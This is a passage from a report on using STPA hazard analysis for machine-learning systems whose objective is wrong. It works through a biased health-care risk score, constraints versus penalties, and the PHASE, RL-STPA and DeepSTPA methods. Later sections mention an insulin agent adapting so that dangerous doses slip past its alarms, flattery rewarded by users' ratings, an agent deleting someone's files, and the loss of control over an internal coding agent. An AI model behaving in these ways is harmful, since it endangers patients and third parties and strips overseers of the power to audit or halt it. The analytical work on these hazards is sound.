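| Medical question-answering model | Including the points on a rubric | The reader's time | Conciseness and relevance |
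| Energy-grid coding agent | Fewer outages | Safety margin before a shutdown | Protection against a large blackout |

The content-feed row comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who simulated a feed with those four attributes. Overall value eventually fell below its starting level no matter which two attributes the objective rewarded.

For each omitted attribute that may lose out, the analyst should ask how far it can fall before something stops it, such as a legal minimum or a reserved budget. Attributes with no such floor deserve attention first. The analyst should also find out who would notice the fall and whether they could change the objective in time.

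### Where the models are too simple

The risk score does not fit the theorem exactly. In their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the objective rewards part of what the person values, but patients don't value high medical spending. Cost served as a proxy because it correlates with need, and Neth notes that the model does not directly cover such proxies. Patients still compete for places, however, and better optimisation can still make matters worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found with their larger cost model.

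Real organisations also rarely optimise one fixed objective indefinitely. Staff ignore targets that seem absurd, managers change priorities, and budget changes shift the limit on resources. These interruptions can prevent the extreme outcomes in the theorem, but they can also hide a slow decline, because each new manager may take the current state as normal.

Finally, the models include only one person, whose values settle every trade-off and who updates the objective when it starts to do harm. A health system, an insurer and a patient may disagree about whether a change is harmful. The people who can change the objective may also benefit from keeping it, as an insurer might if the patients who lose out are the ones who cost it least.

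## Turning hazards into constraints and design changes

An STPA produces a list of constraints, each traceable to a loss. Engineers and managers then choose design changes that enforce the constraints. When a wrong objective causes the harm, they can change the objective, place a limit outside it, measure the loss directly, or give someone the authority to revise or suspend the objective. These responses work best together because each can fail in a different way.

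### From a loss to a design change

Here is one complete chain for the health-care risk score.

| Stage | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | L-1: Patients with serious needs go without extra care |
| Hazard | H-1: The programme allots places by a ranking that departs from medical need |
| System constraint | SC-1: The programme must allot places in line with medical need |
| Unsafe control action | T-3: The developer sets the target before comparing the candidates with measures of patients' health |
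| Controller constraint | The developer must make that comparison before setting the target |
| Design change | The manufacturer releases no model until a reviewer has checked patients' health at each score, group by group |

Someone who wants to drop a requirement can use the chain to check why it exists. A project manager short of time might see the reviewer's check as paperwork, but can trace it back to L-1 and find out whom it protects. An analyst can also read the chain downwards to find constraints that nobody is enforcing because they have no design change below them.

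Safety engineers traditionally prefer to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they try to reduce how often it arises, then to control it so that it seldom leads to a loss, and finally to limit the damage. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses much the same four levels for software that contains machine learning. A health system could eliminate H-1 by dropping the ranking and admitting everyone who meets a clinical standard, if it could afford the places. A better label would reduce the hazard. Staff could control it by searching each month for very ill patients with low scores and giving them places held in reserve. They could limit the damage by offering urgent appointments to patients the programme had already passed over.

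The later options rank lower because they depend on people noticing a problem and having time to act. Eliminating one hazard can create another, for example if the programme admits twice as many patients without hiring more nurses.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on different labels, and the results show how much difference this response can make. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. The table shows the share of each outcome that patients at or above the 97th percentile accounted for.

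| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An insurer would lose little by predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost, because the chronic-conditions model found almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model. The avoidable-cost model did better than the total-cost model on both avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

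The researchers also tried a smaller change with the manufacturer, replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The index cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers hoped to include a better predictor in a future version of the software.

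Evidence about later practice is patchy. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) draw on work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. They found models with the wrong target far more often than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. Their evidence comes from consulting experience, not a survey. Sheth and colleagues describe cost and hospital-use scores as still typical in Medicaid, which suggests that the audit did not change the industry's habits.

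A new label can fail because it is another proxy. For example, doctors diagnose chronic conditions only in patients who come to see them. The playbook describes an organisation that wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar. A model trained on everyone would have treated untested patients as if their blood sugar were low. The organisation instead trained the model on tested patients, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. In early results, these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

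Changing the label can also change who gets help more than managers expect. When Sheth and colleagues ranked the same patients by predicted hospital use and by predicted benefit, the top thirds of the two lists overlapped by only 20.4%. Physicians who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses, denied prescriptions or recent social problems, while the risk ranking favoured people with many chronic conditions. Stakeholders who define need as how sick someone is might object to the benefit ranking, even though it reduced hospital visits.

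Sometimes developers have no better label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample, which may be enough to test which inputs to use. They also give a rule for excluding an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, including the area would improve a forecast of arrests but worsen a forecast of crime.

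### Placing a limit outside the objective

Suppose a programme has 100 places, and its managers want at least 40 to go to very ill patients who spend little. The software scores 10 points for each place it gives to a high spender and 7 for each place it gives to one of these patients. Its score therefore rises by 3 points whenever it moves a place from one of these patients to a high spender.

The managers could add a penalty to the objective for each place that very ill patients fall short of 40. If the penalty is 2 points, each switch below 40 still earns the software 1 point, so it gives all 100 places to high spenders. If the penalty is 4 points, each switch below 40 loses 1 point, so the software stops at 40. But if high spenders become more expensive and earn 12 points each, a switch gains 5 points before the penalty, and a penalty of 4 no longer prevents it. The table shows how many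 places go to very ill patients.

| Rule | High spenders earn 10 points | High spenders earn 12 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of 2 points per missing place | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 4 points per missing place | 40 | 0 |
| Enforced minimum of 40 places | 40 | 40 |

The break-even penalty, first 3 points and then 5, is the constraint's shadow price, which is the number of points lost for each reserved place. A penalty works only while it exceeds the shadow price, which managers rarely know. An enforced minimum prevents the software from choosing a forbidden allocation, however many points it would gain.

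The shape of the penalty also affects how closely the system meets the constraint. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, explains that smooth penalties, such as the square of a violation, typically match a constraint exactly only as their weight approaches infinity. In the original example, where a switch gains 3 points, a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the shortfall would leave the programme 15 places short, and a weight ten times larger would still leave it one or two short.

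Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured this effect in simulated buildings. Their controller had to keep rooms at a comfortable temperature while limiting energy costs and carbon emissions. Two versions used the same model and solver, but one imposed a penalty for discomfort and the other a limit on it. In 30 training scenarios, a penalty weight of 10,000 worked as well as the limit. A weight of 3,000 cut energy and carbon costs by 3% but caused about six times as much discomfort. In 48 new buildings, the weight of 10,000 scored 3.9% worse than the limit overall, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varied with the building and climate.

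Penalties are sometimes the better choice. When Chen and colleagues re-scored the training runs with much less weight on comfort, the penalty beat the limit by up to 28%. A limit suits a requirement that people won't trade away, but it wastes resources if they would have accepted a trade. The programme's managers therefore have to decide whether the 40 places are a requirement or a preference.

A limit also fails if the system can't detect violations. The reserved places are easy to count, but very ill patients who spend little are hard to recognise. If staff identified illness from past spending, the reserved places would go to the wrong people. Staff could also meet the minimum on paper by choosing the mildest cases that qualify.

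A hospital can apply its own rule even if the manufacturer won't change the label. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme that kept the cost score and the enrolment rate in each score band, but chose the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band. Black patients would have made up 26.9% of those enrolled, compared with 19.2% in reality. Choosing by predicted chronic conditions alone would have raised the figure only slightly further, to 29.2%.

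### Should the model enforce the limit itself?

Dobbe argues against relying on the objective function for safety. Training a model to maximise an objective can make unsafe outputs less likely, but it can't rule them out. In 2022, Dobbe also saw no workable, scalable way to build safety constraints into training. Designers should therefore expect the model to fail and examine the measures that take effect when it does.

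Dobbe's example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway. US investigators found that the system could not identify the lorry and that its design let the driver stay disengaged for long periods. Dobbe suggests that the manufacturer either make such predictable scenes detectable or restrict the vision system to situations where its errors can't create a hazard. The restriction would protect people even if the model's training had gone wrong in ways nobody knew about.

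In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which means building a system that stays safe without relying on trust in the model. They would have engineers treat the model as a black box, check its outputs from outside while it runs, and add layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. They call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and argue that training can only imperfectly suppress a language model's harmful outputs, because each defect is rare and there are huge numbers of them.

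Their short position paper does more to assert that alignment is intractable than to demonstrate it. External checks can also inherit a wrong objective. For example, a guard that compared the risk score with patients' actual costs would have approved the score. The people who specify the guard therefore need to work from the list of losses, not from the model's target. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is also hard to specify or check for general-purpose systems, and the guard may itself have to use AI.

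Others want the limit to be part of training. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticise the common practice of adding a requirement to the training objective with a fixed weight. The weight sets a trade-off rather than a limit, so developers can relax the requirement by lowering the weight and present the change as routine tuning. If they instead specified a maximum rate of unsafe answers, everyone could see when they raised it.

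Fixed weights can also make the right answer unreachable. Suppose a developer wants the smallest value of cos x for x between 0 and π/2, as long as sin x is no more than 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. With a fixed weight c, the developer would minimise

cos x + c sin x,

and the minimum is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the result is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the result is x = 0, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. No weight produces π/6. The criticism doesn't extend to penalties that apply only to violations, like the one for missing places.

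Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that target the limit directly. One such method raises the weight while the model breaks the limit and lowers it when the model more than meets the limit. In an example they replicate from earlier work, developers wanted at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero. Finding a fixed weight that achieved this took seven training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

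Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. The adjustable weight in Chen and colleagues' experiments also limited only the average violation, so individual steps could still exceed the limit. This matters for the risk score because good average compliance doesn't help a patient who misses out. But external enforcement had a drawback too. When software corrected a learned controller's actions before use, the controller met the comfort requirement from the start, but its performance deteriorated with longer training and the controller with the adjustable weight overtook it. It seems sensible to train the model to respect the limit where possible and still enforce the limit externally.

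### Measuring the loss instead of the proxy

SC-2, the constraint that someone must detect a bad ranking and help the patients it passed over, requires feedback about health. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend routinely charting the audit's comparison, plotting average need at each score separately for Black and White patients. They warn that no automated check can find a wrong target, because a person first has to say what the right one is.

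The best measure depends on the decision. At one academic medical centre, researchers studied an emergency-department triage index based partly on the resources a patient was likely to use. Doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the medical records. The index was better at catching these conditions in White patients than in Black patients. The team concentrated on missed cases because an unnecessary rapid assessment has little downside. In a care programme with few places, an unnecessary admission takes help away from someone else, so average need at each score is a better measure.

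Such feedback can leave out the people who were harmed, since patients who never see a doctor have no blood pressure readings. Checking several measures helps only if some of them come from outside clinic visits. The feedback can also arrive too late for the frequent updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model relies on, because a count of next year's chronic conditions takes a year to collect.

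### Naming who may revise or suspend the objective

A chart of patients' needs is useful only if someone who sees it can change the score. The playbook advises each organisation to appoint a senior executive as steward of its algorithms, supported by a diverse committee. The steward keeps a list of the algorithms in use and what each one predicts, and arranges regular audits. If an audit finds bias, the organisation should first try retraining the algorithm on a better label, then look for better data, and suspend or abandon it if neither works.

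Regulators can also demand a suspension. In 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using an algorithm called Impact Pro unless it could show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The company replied that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Those measures might help a doctor who was already looking at a patient's record, but they would not correct a ranking based on forecast cost.

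Naming a steward can fail if that person has responsibility without power. Dobbe cites critics who say that human oversight has offered shallow protection, and that frontline staff take the blame for failures they could barely influence. If a hospital only licenses a product, its steward may be unable to retrain it, so the contract should require the manufacturer to act on audit findings. The steward may also answer to managers who benefit from the current target. A steward will hesitate to suspend a score if staff have no other way to choose patients, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as a short list of clinical criteria.

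### Analysing the new controls

Each of these responses adds control actions, which can also be unsafe. Hong and colleagues show how to check these new actions, using a chatbot that recommends hiking trails as an example. The chatbot had few safeguards to analyse, so they designed some to address the hazards and then analysed those designs.

The analysts used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suggest ideas at most stages. The analysis covered 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails, and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Working through the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, with people supervising how finely to divide them. One of the 50 was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Its developers could easily miss this hazard if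 they thought only about pleasing hikers.

The model then helped produce 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard. The researchers pursued three hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They judged the risks and costs themselves, and adopted, changed or combined the model's suggestions. One result was a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot's performance.

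A search for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios showed that the monitoring plan was naive, because nothing ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, recognise a problem, or keep paying attention after many false alarms. The revised plan added automated alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator each month.

The paper doesn't compare this process with a team working without a language model, so the counts are not evidence of a better analysis. Some of the hazards are poorly written. One is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which names a solution too early. A better version might be "the chatbot keeps recommending dangerous trails without anyone noticing", a problem that hikers' reports or regular test questions could also address.

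The same check would improve the requirement to reserve 40 places in the care programme. Managers might release unfilled places too early, before newly ill patients have received a diagnosis. They might also keep the minimum at 40 after the number of very ill patients has doubled. The programme would therefore need a rule for when to release places and a date for reviewing the minimum.

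## Adapting the analysis to machine learning

Engineers can read the rule an aircraft's brake unit follows, they know what the unit can do, and its place in the control structure stays the same for years. They can't count on any of this with a model that has learned its behaviour from data. Some researchers therefore apply STPA almost unchanged to the people and processes around the model, while others test the model itself until it does something dangerous.

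### How a learned controller differs

To fill in a table of unsafe control actions, an analyst needs a list of control actions. But a drone trained by reinforcement learning turns sensor readings directly into flight commands. Its developers never wrote an "avoid the tree" command, so the analyst can't look one up and ask when it would be unsafe.

A learned controller's capabilities are also uncertain. People can type anything into a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, so its developers can't list everything it will do. Retraining or updating the model can change how it responds to a description it used to handle safely.

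An AI system's role may also shift between adviser and decision-maker. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analyse software from a Dutch hospital that estimates whether a premature baby is developing sepsis, a dangerous infection, and warns the physician. If physicians may ignore the warning, it is feedback, and the physician is at the top of the control structure. If the hospital requires them to use it, the software moves above the physician and the warning becomes a control action. The researchers drew a diagram for each case.

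The two diagrams lead to different questions about the same software. When the physician decides, the analyst asks how a tired or inexperienced physician might misread a warning. A false alarm is itself an unsafe control action if the software decides, because it can lead directly to antibiotics the baby doesn't need.

A hospital's written policy may not show which diagram is right. For many patients, the health-care risk score only prompted doctors to make a decision, yet those decisions barely changed the racial mix of the programme. Since STPA assumes the worst case, it makes sense to analyse the diagram that gives the software more authority, unless there is evidence that staff regularly overrule the software.

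### Three case studies and a guideline

Rismani and colleagues chose three systems that use different kinds of machine learning, including the sepsis software, and applied STPA to them. They then wrote a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

| | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Storyboarding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | A linear regression that estimates a baby's risk | A reinforcement-learning agent that sets doses for an artificial pancreas | A text-to-image model that a film-maker uses to plan a video |
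| Sources of information | Published articles and two people who helped build the software | Two reinforcement-learning experts, who met the lead researcher regularly for about six months | Workshops with 15 participants, eight interviews and public documentation |
| Parts analysed | Collecting data; developing the model; clinical use | Designing the agent; running it in the device; patient care | Preparing training data; combining the model with safety filters; the film-maker's use |

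None of the medical systems was making decisions about patients. The hospital was running the sepsis software in the background for research, and the insulin agent existed only as a research project. The lead researcher carried out the analyses with help from the others, and checked the hazards with experts and against published work. Each of the three parts took 10 to 12 hours for the storyboarding case.

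The researchers drew the system boundaries around activities such as preparing data, which developers can control, because they can't directly control what a model learns. One hazard in the sepsis case shows why this is useful. The software is supposed to raise an alarm before a doctor suspects sepsis, but the training data might include information that exists only because a doctor already suspected it. For example, a blood test may be on record because someone was worried about the baby. A model could use such clues to score well in testing and then give no early warning.

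PHASE sorts losses into three classes. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as the death of a baby or injury to a diabetic patient. Performance-related losses include lost time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses arise from how a system affects people and society, such as a breach of privacy, a patient's loss of autonomy, or a narrower range of images. The guideline recommends listing four to six losses, and no more than ten.

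The performance class includes failure to meet measures such as accuracy, which brings back the problem of copying losses from the objective. The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, software that estimates for a judge whether a defendant will reoffend. One of the listed hazards is that the model "cannot predict recidivism accurately". If the training data recorded arrests instead of offences, a model could predict its label accurately and still be unfair to people in heavily policed areas. The example also lists "loss of justice", which gives an analyst a reason to look further, but it doesn't list the hazard that the model might be predicting the wrong thing.

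### Unsafe actions and growing capabilities

PHASE also sorts unsafe control actions into three kinds:

- **Functional.** A controller malfunctions or performs badly, as when the insulin pump releases too little insulin.
- **Poor design or misuse.** A team makes a bad decision, such as designing filters for training images around English and handling other languages badly.
- **Poor communication or coordination.** The team responsible for ethical and legal requirements sends them late, so the product team prepares the data without them.

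The last kind is easy to miss when testing the finished model. In the storyboarding case, many of the 22 unsafe control actions in data preparation involved these two teams. The responsible team might have too many reviews to finish on time, or have to guess how people would use the product because nobody had told them.

This sorting partly departs from Leveson and Thomas's method, in which the third step covers what a controller does and the fourth covers why. "The pump delivers too little insulin" is one unsafe control action, whether a valve is stuck or the agent requested too little. Labeling it a malfunction in the third step could lead an analyst to inspect the pump and overlook the agent's objective.

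The insulin analysis avoids this because it covers the agent's design separately. In the fourth step of the analysis of the working device, a badly designed reward function is one of seven possible reasons for a wrong dose. The analysis of the design work treats specifying the reward function badly as itself an unsafe control action by the developer. One loss scenario describes a reward that favours short-term drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

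For the fourth step, PHASE adds a class of scenario in which a system's capabilities outgrow its safeguards. People design a safeguard for what a model can do and how they expect it to be used. Retraining or an update then changes the model, or people start using it for something else, and nobody revises the safeguard. In the storyboarding case, a team might keep filter thresholds set for a different use. Hong and colleagues found a similar risk in their hiking chatbot, where data scientists might trust a newer language model and install it without checking how it works with the service that supplies trail information.

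In a hypothetical scenario, an insulin agent continues to adapt after a patient takes it home. The device's alarm thresholds suit the small, frequent doses the agent gave during testing. The agent learns to give larger doses less often, so a dangerous dose no longer stands out from the normal ones. No part has broken, and the agent may be receiving more reward than before.

Leveson and Thomas already include control algorithms that become inadequate over time, so Rismani and colleagues go too far in calling this class unique to AI. The difference is that a learned controller can itself change, whereas a conventional controller usually becomes inadequate because its surroundings change. An analyst can cover such changes by treating "install the update" and "approve a new use" as control actions, each with a person responsible for rechecking the safeguards.

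### Did STPA need so few changes?

*From Silos to Systems* concludes that STPA's concepts and steps readily apply to AI systems with a few adaptations. This is convincing as a claim about the procedure. The researchers completed all four steps for three very different systems, and in the storyboarding case they found many social or ethical risks without altering the method to look for them.

Work on conventional software supports the same conclusion. *System Safety for Health Information Technology*, a 2025 report from MIT, used STPA to study computer systems at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including software that supports clinical decisions. It found that feedback went unused or arrived late, and that nobody was responsible for the clinical rules. A trained model could have an outdated target for the same reasons, and an analyst could use STPA to find them.

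Less reassuringly, the analysis requires a lot of judgement. Rismani and colleagues say that the first step "required a substantive reinterpretation", because analysts had to decide which social harms counted as losses and where each system ended. They acknowledge that the analyst's values affect the result, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. They also note that a diagram of control and feedback represents joint decisions and social influence poorly, although physicians and developers often work together in that way.

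The case studies can't show that the adaptations were sufficient. The same researcher led the analyses and developed the guideline, no other team analysed the same systems with ordinary STPA, and nobody could compare the predicted hazards with harm to patients. Four people tried an early draft, and students on a graduate course tested the guideline. These trials are better evidence that people can follow the guideline than that using it leads them to the right hazards.

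STPA also needed few changes partly because the researchers did not analyze the learned model itself. The people they consulted could see little of what the models had learned and had little control over it. Limiting the analysis to data, design and use made the problem manageable, but an analyst who follows PHASE can finish the analysis without knowing how the trained model will behave in a new situation.

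### Testing a learned policy

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) analyses that behaviour directly. It examines a policy, the learned rule that a reinforcement-learning agent uses to choose its actions. The example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver each package within 0.5 metres of the target.

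The analysis begins like any STPA, by identifying losses, such as injury, and hazards, such as coming too close to an obstacle. It then replaces the control structure with a breakdown of the mission into subtasks. An analyst can divide the mission by time, group moments when the neural network's internal activity is similar, or ask experts where each subtask begins and ends. Dividing successful flights by time produced three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

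The drone trains on the whole mission with one reward function, so it can learn behaviour that links the phases, but the researchers test it on each subtask separately. For obstacle avoidance, they start the drone at a fixed distance from a tree and place its target on the other side.

The analyst then treats each subtask as a control action. The analyst can't list the drone's individual commands in advance, but can ask when "avoid obstacles" would be unsafe. The drone might not avoid a tree, might swerve when nothing is there, might react too late, or might not turn far enough.

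To find loss scenarios, the researchers disturb the simulation and see what goes wrong. The disturbances can include noisy or blocked sensors, slow motors, fog, wind and moving obstacles. The demonstration reports results for wind and for different arrangements of trees, after 20 million training steps. Here are the success rates for avoiding a single tree.

| Wind speed | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
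| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. The researchers attribute the failures in medium wind mainly to manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. The drop in stronger wind is large enough to take seriously, but the researchers describe only 20 flights in each of the conditions they examined closely. A drone that succeeds in all 20 could still have a true failure rate of about 14%.

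The 100% success rate also includes flights in which a hazard occurred. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone broke a safety constraint by flying closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres. Those flights counted as successes because they did not end in a loss, but coming too close is the first hazard on the researchers' own list. The drone also failed in 5% of tests in winds of 4.5 metres per second. These results don't support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to that speed, around obstacles like those in its training.

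The analysis then produces two kinds of requirement: limits on where and when the drone may fly, and changes to its training. To address the wind, the researchers added training stages with increasingly strong wind, each lasting three million steps. For the close passes, they changed the reward function to penalise flying too near an obstacle. They leave the results for future work, so the demonstration does not show whether either change helped.

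RL-STPA therefore treats the reward function as something to adjust when tests go badly. The analysis leaves out the people who chose the reward, because it replaces the control structure with mission phases. A team could correct this reward without finding out why it failed to enforce the separation rule, then make the same mistake with its next drone. Adding the development team to the analysis as a controller would be a simple remedy.

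Senczyszyn and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests link failures to conditions such as wind without explaining the network's decisions. They add that the tests can miss rare cases and that a real forest may differ from the simulated one.

### The 2023 survey and what followed

Earlier work mostly analysed systems as if the learning had already finished. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* surveyed 31 papers published between 2015 and 2023, and self-driving vehicles were the most common subject. Only two papers modelled development as well as operation. None looked inside a learned component, so an analyst might find that a vehicle's vision system could miss a pedestrian but not trace the problem to the training data or the network's design.

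The survey's researchers proposed DeepSTPA to fill both gaps. It adds control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment, and it represents the layers of the neural network separately. In their automatic braking example, the developer's unsafe control actions include a wrong training setting as well as the incomplete reward function. Inside the network, a layer might scan its input in steps so large that it misses important details.

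The DeepSTPA paper compares its method with another team's ordinary STPA of a braking system. It rates its own results "comprehensive" and the earlier ones "partial", but rates DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. This is weak evidence that the method works better, because the paper gives no counts of the hazards each analysis found, and a diagram with more control actions will produce a larger number of unsafe ones.

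Later researchers have adapted standard STPA in other ways. PHASE also covers development, including the teams, deadlines and missing communication behind each stage. RL-STPA tests how a policy behaves instead of tracing faults through its layers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* offers prompts that help analysts think of AI-specific causes for each part of a control loop. But it covers only a simple control loop in operation and does not address alignment, so it leaves open whether the system has the right objective.

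### Wrong objective or poor learning?

The methods differ in when they can reveal a wrong objective and in whether they can distinguish it from one that the model has learned badly.

| Method | Where a wrong objective can appear | Where poor learning can appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PHASE | Step 1, if someone names a loss that the objective ignores; steps 3 and 4, if the analysis covers the developer's choices | Step 4, as a scenario about poor training |
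| DeepSTPA | Step 3, as an incomplete reward function | Steps 3 and 4, as wrong training settings, faulty layers or too little varied experience |
| RL-STPA | Step 4, when the trained system breaks a safety constraint in a test | Step 4, in the same tests |
| Hong and colleagues' version of STPA | Step 1, through a wide search for stakeholders and their values | From the start, because it treats the model as an unreliable component |

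Analysts can use PHASE and DeepSTPA to ask whether the objective could cause harm before training begins, when it is easiest to change. But an analyst who writes "the reward function is incomplete" at that stage has identified only a possible problem. RL-STPA shows what a particular system does, but only late in the process, and the test results alone don't reveal the cause. With Hong and colleagues' approach, an analyst who expects the model to be unreliable may overlook the objective and blame the model for harm that a perfectly reliable one would also have caused.

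With a reinforcement-learning system, developers can often separate the two causes by scoring the behaviour they wanted with the reward function they used. Suppose a drone gets 100 points for reaching its target and loses one point for every second of flight. One route passes 0.10 metres from a tree and takes 10 seconds. Another stays 0.30 metres away and takes 12 seconds. The last column adds a penalty, charged once per flight, of

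5 × (0.25 − closest distance) / 0.25

whenever the drone comes closer than 0.25 metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues used a penalty of this form to evaluate obstacle avoidance, but the routes and the other points are invented.

| Route | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the tree | 90 | 87 |
| Farther from the tree | 88 | 88 |

Without the penalty, the close route scores higher, so a drone that takes it has learned the wrong objective well. Adding the penalty makes the safer route score higher, and a drone that still flies close has not learned its objective well. The penalty would be too small if the safer route took 14 seconds, because that route would score 86 and the route close to the tree would again score higher.

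In the real demonstration, crashing in the wind presumably earned less than arriving, so those failures probably reflect poor learning. More training in wind is a sensible response. The close passes could come from poor learning or from the reward itself, because Senczyszyn and colleagues say only that the original reward included basic safety constraints. They could find out which by comparing that reward's scores for a close pass and a wider route.

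The comparison works only if someone proposes a better behaviour, which again depends on the list of losses, and if the system is physically capable of that behaviour. If no drone of that size could hold its course in a strong wind, a higher score for holding course would not show that the training was at fault.

Developers can make the same comparison for a model that predicts a label. The models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained included one that predicted cost and one that predicted chronic conditions. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model cost less in total. That model found more of the sickest patients, but its ranking was worse by the cost objective, so training the software to predict cost more accurately would not have led to that ranking.

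## Analysing general-purpose models and the companies that deploy them

The health-care risk score had one short, explicit objective. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chat assistants and coding agents, has no single written objective for an analyst to check. Its objectives depend on the rewards used in training, the developer's written policies, the user's instructions and, less directly, the targets that companies set for their staff. Different people control each of these, so an analyst has to study the company as well as the model.

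### An objective in several places

Training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written for policymakers. For example, a developer may want a product that gives accurate and helpful information, but train the model to predict the next word in a text. Developers then train it further by rewarding the behaviour they prefer.

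Some companies publish policies describing how their general-purpose models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer answer. The company concedes that its goals are too broad to dictate specific actions when those goals conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction therefore has a level of authority. A user who asks for a mocking "roast" can override the default policy against abuse, but no user can override the rule against helping to make a bomb. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between its own wishes, those of businesses that build on its Claude models, and those of end users.

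Policies also shape training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude and states that it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). A badly worded sentence in a policy could therefore influence what training rewards.

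Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to get a failing program working by the end of the day. Training rewarded the agent for code that passes tests, the developer's policy forbids destructive actions, and the engineer's employer counts how many tasks each team finishes. The agent could meet the engineer's request and all three of these criteria with code that nobody on the team understands. Each part of the objective is reasonable for its own purpose, but none requires code that people can maintain.

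### Who sets each part

The control structure below expands a simpler one from *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 conference essay named after Leveson's book. Many of the entries are assumptions, which an analyst would have to check at a particular company.

| Controller | What they set | Feedback they receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators and courts | Legal duties, such as reporting incidents | Companies' reports; complaints and lawsuits |
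| Company leadership | Targets for growth and release dates; limits on acceptable risk | Revenue, usage figures and summaries of test results |
| Policy team | Written rules for the model's behaviour | Samples of conversations; complaints |
| Training team | Rewards and training data | Reward scores, test results and users' ratings |
| Business that builds on the model | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Sales, activity logs and customer complaints |
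| User | The task | The model's answer or finished work |

A company's leadership and training team mostly see results on measures the company chose. Users' ratings come from outside the company, but they can reward flattery, the problem that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. The model may also harm someone who has never used it, such as the owner of files that an agent deletes. That person can complain only after finding out which company was responsible.

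The structure can also change as companies give AI more of their own work. The conference essay points out that automating research leaves fewer people to scrutinise decisions or report a problem.

### A coding agent inside a generic company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 study by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, analyses a coding agent that an AI company uses for its own work. Such an agent can change the company's software and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test later models. The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt these changes in time to prevent serious harm.

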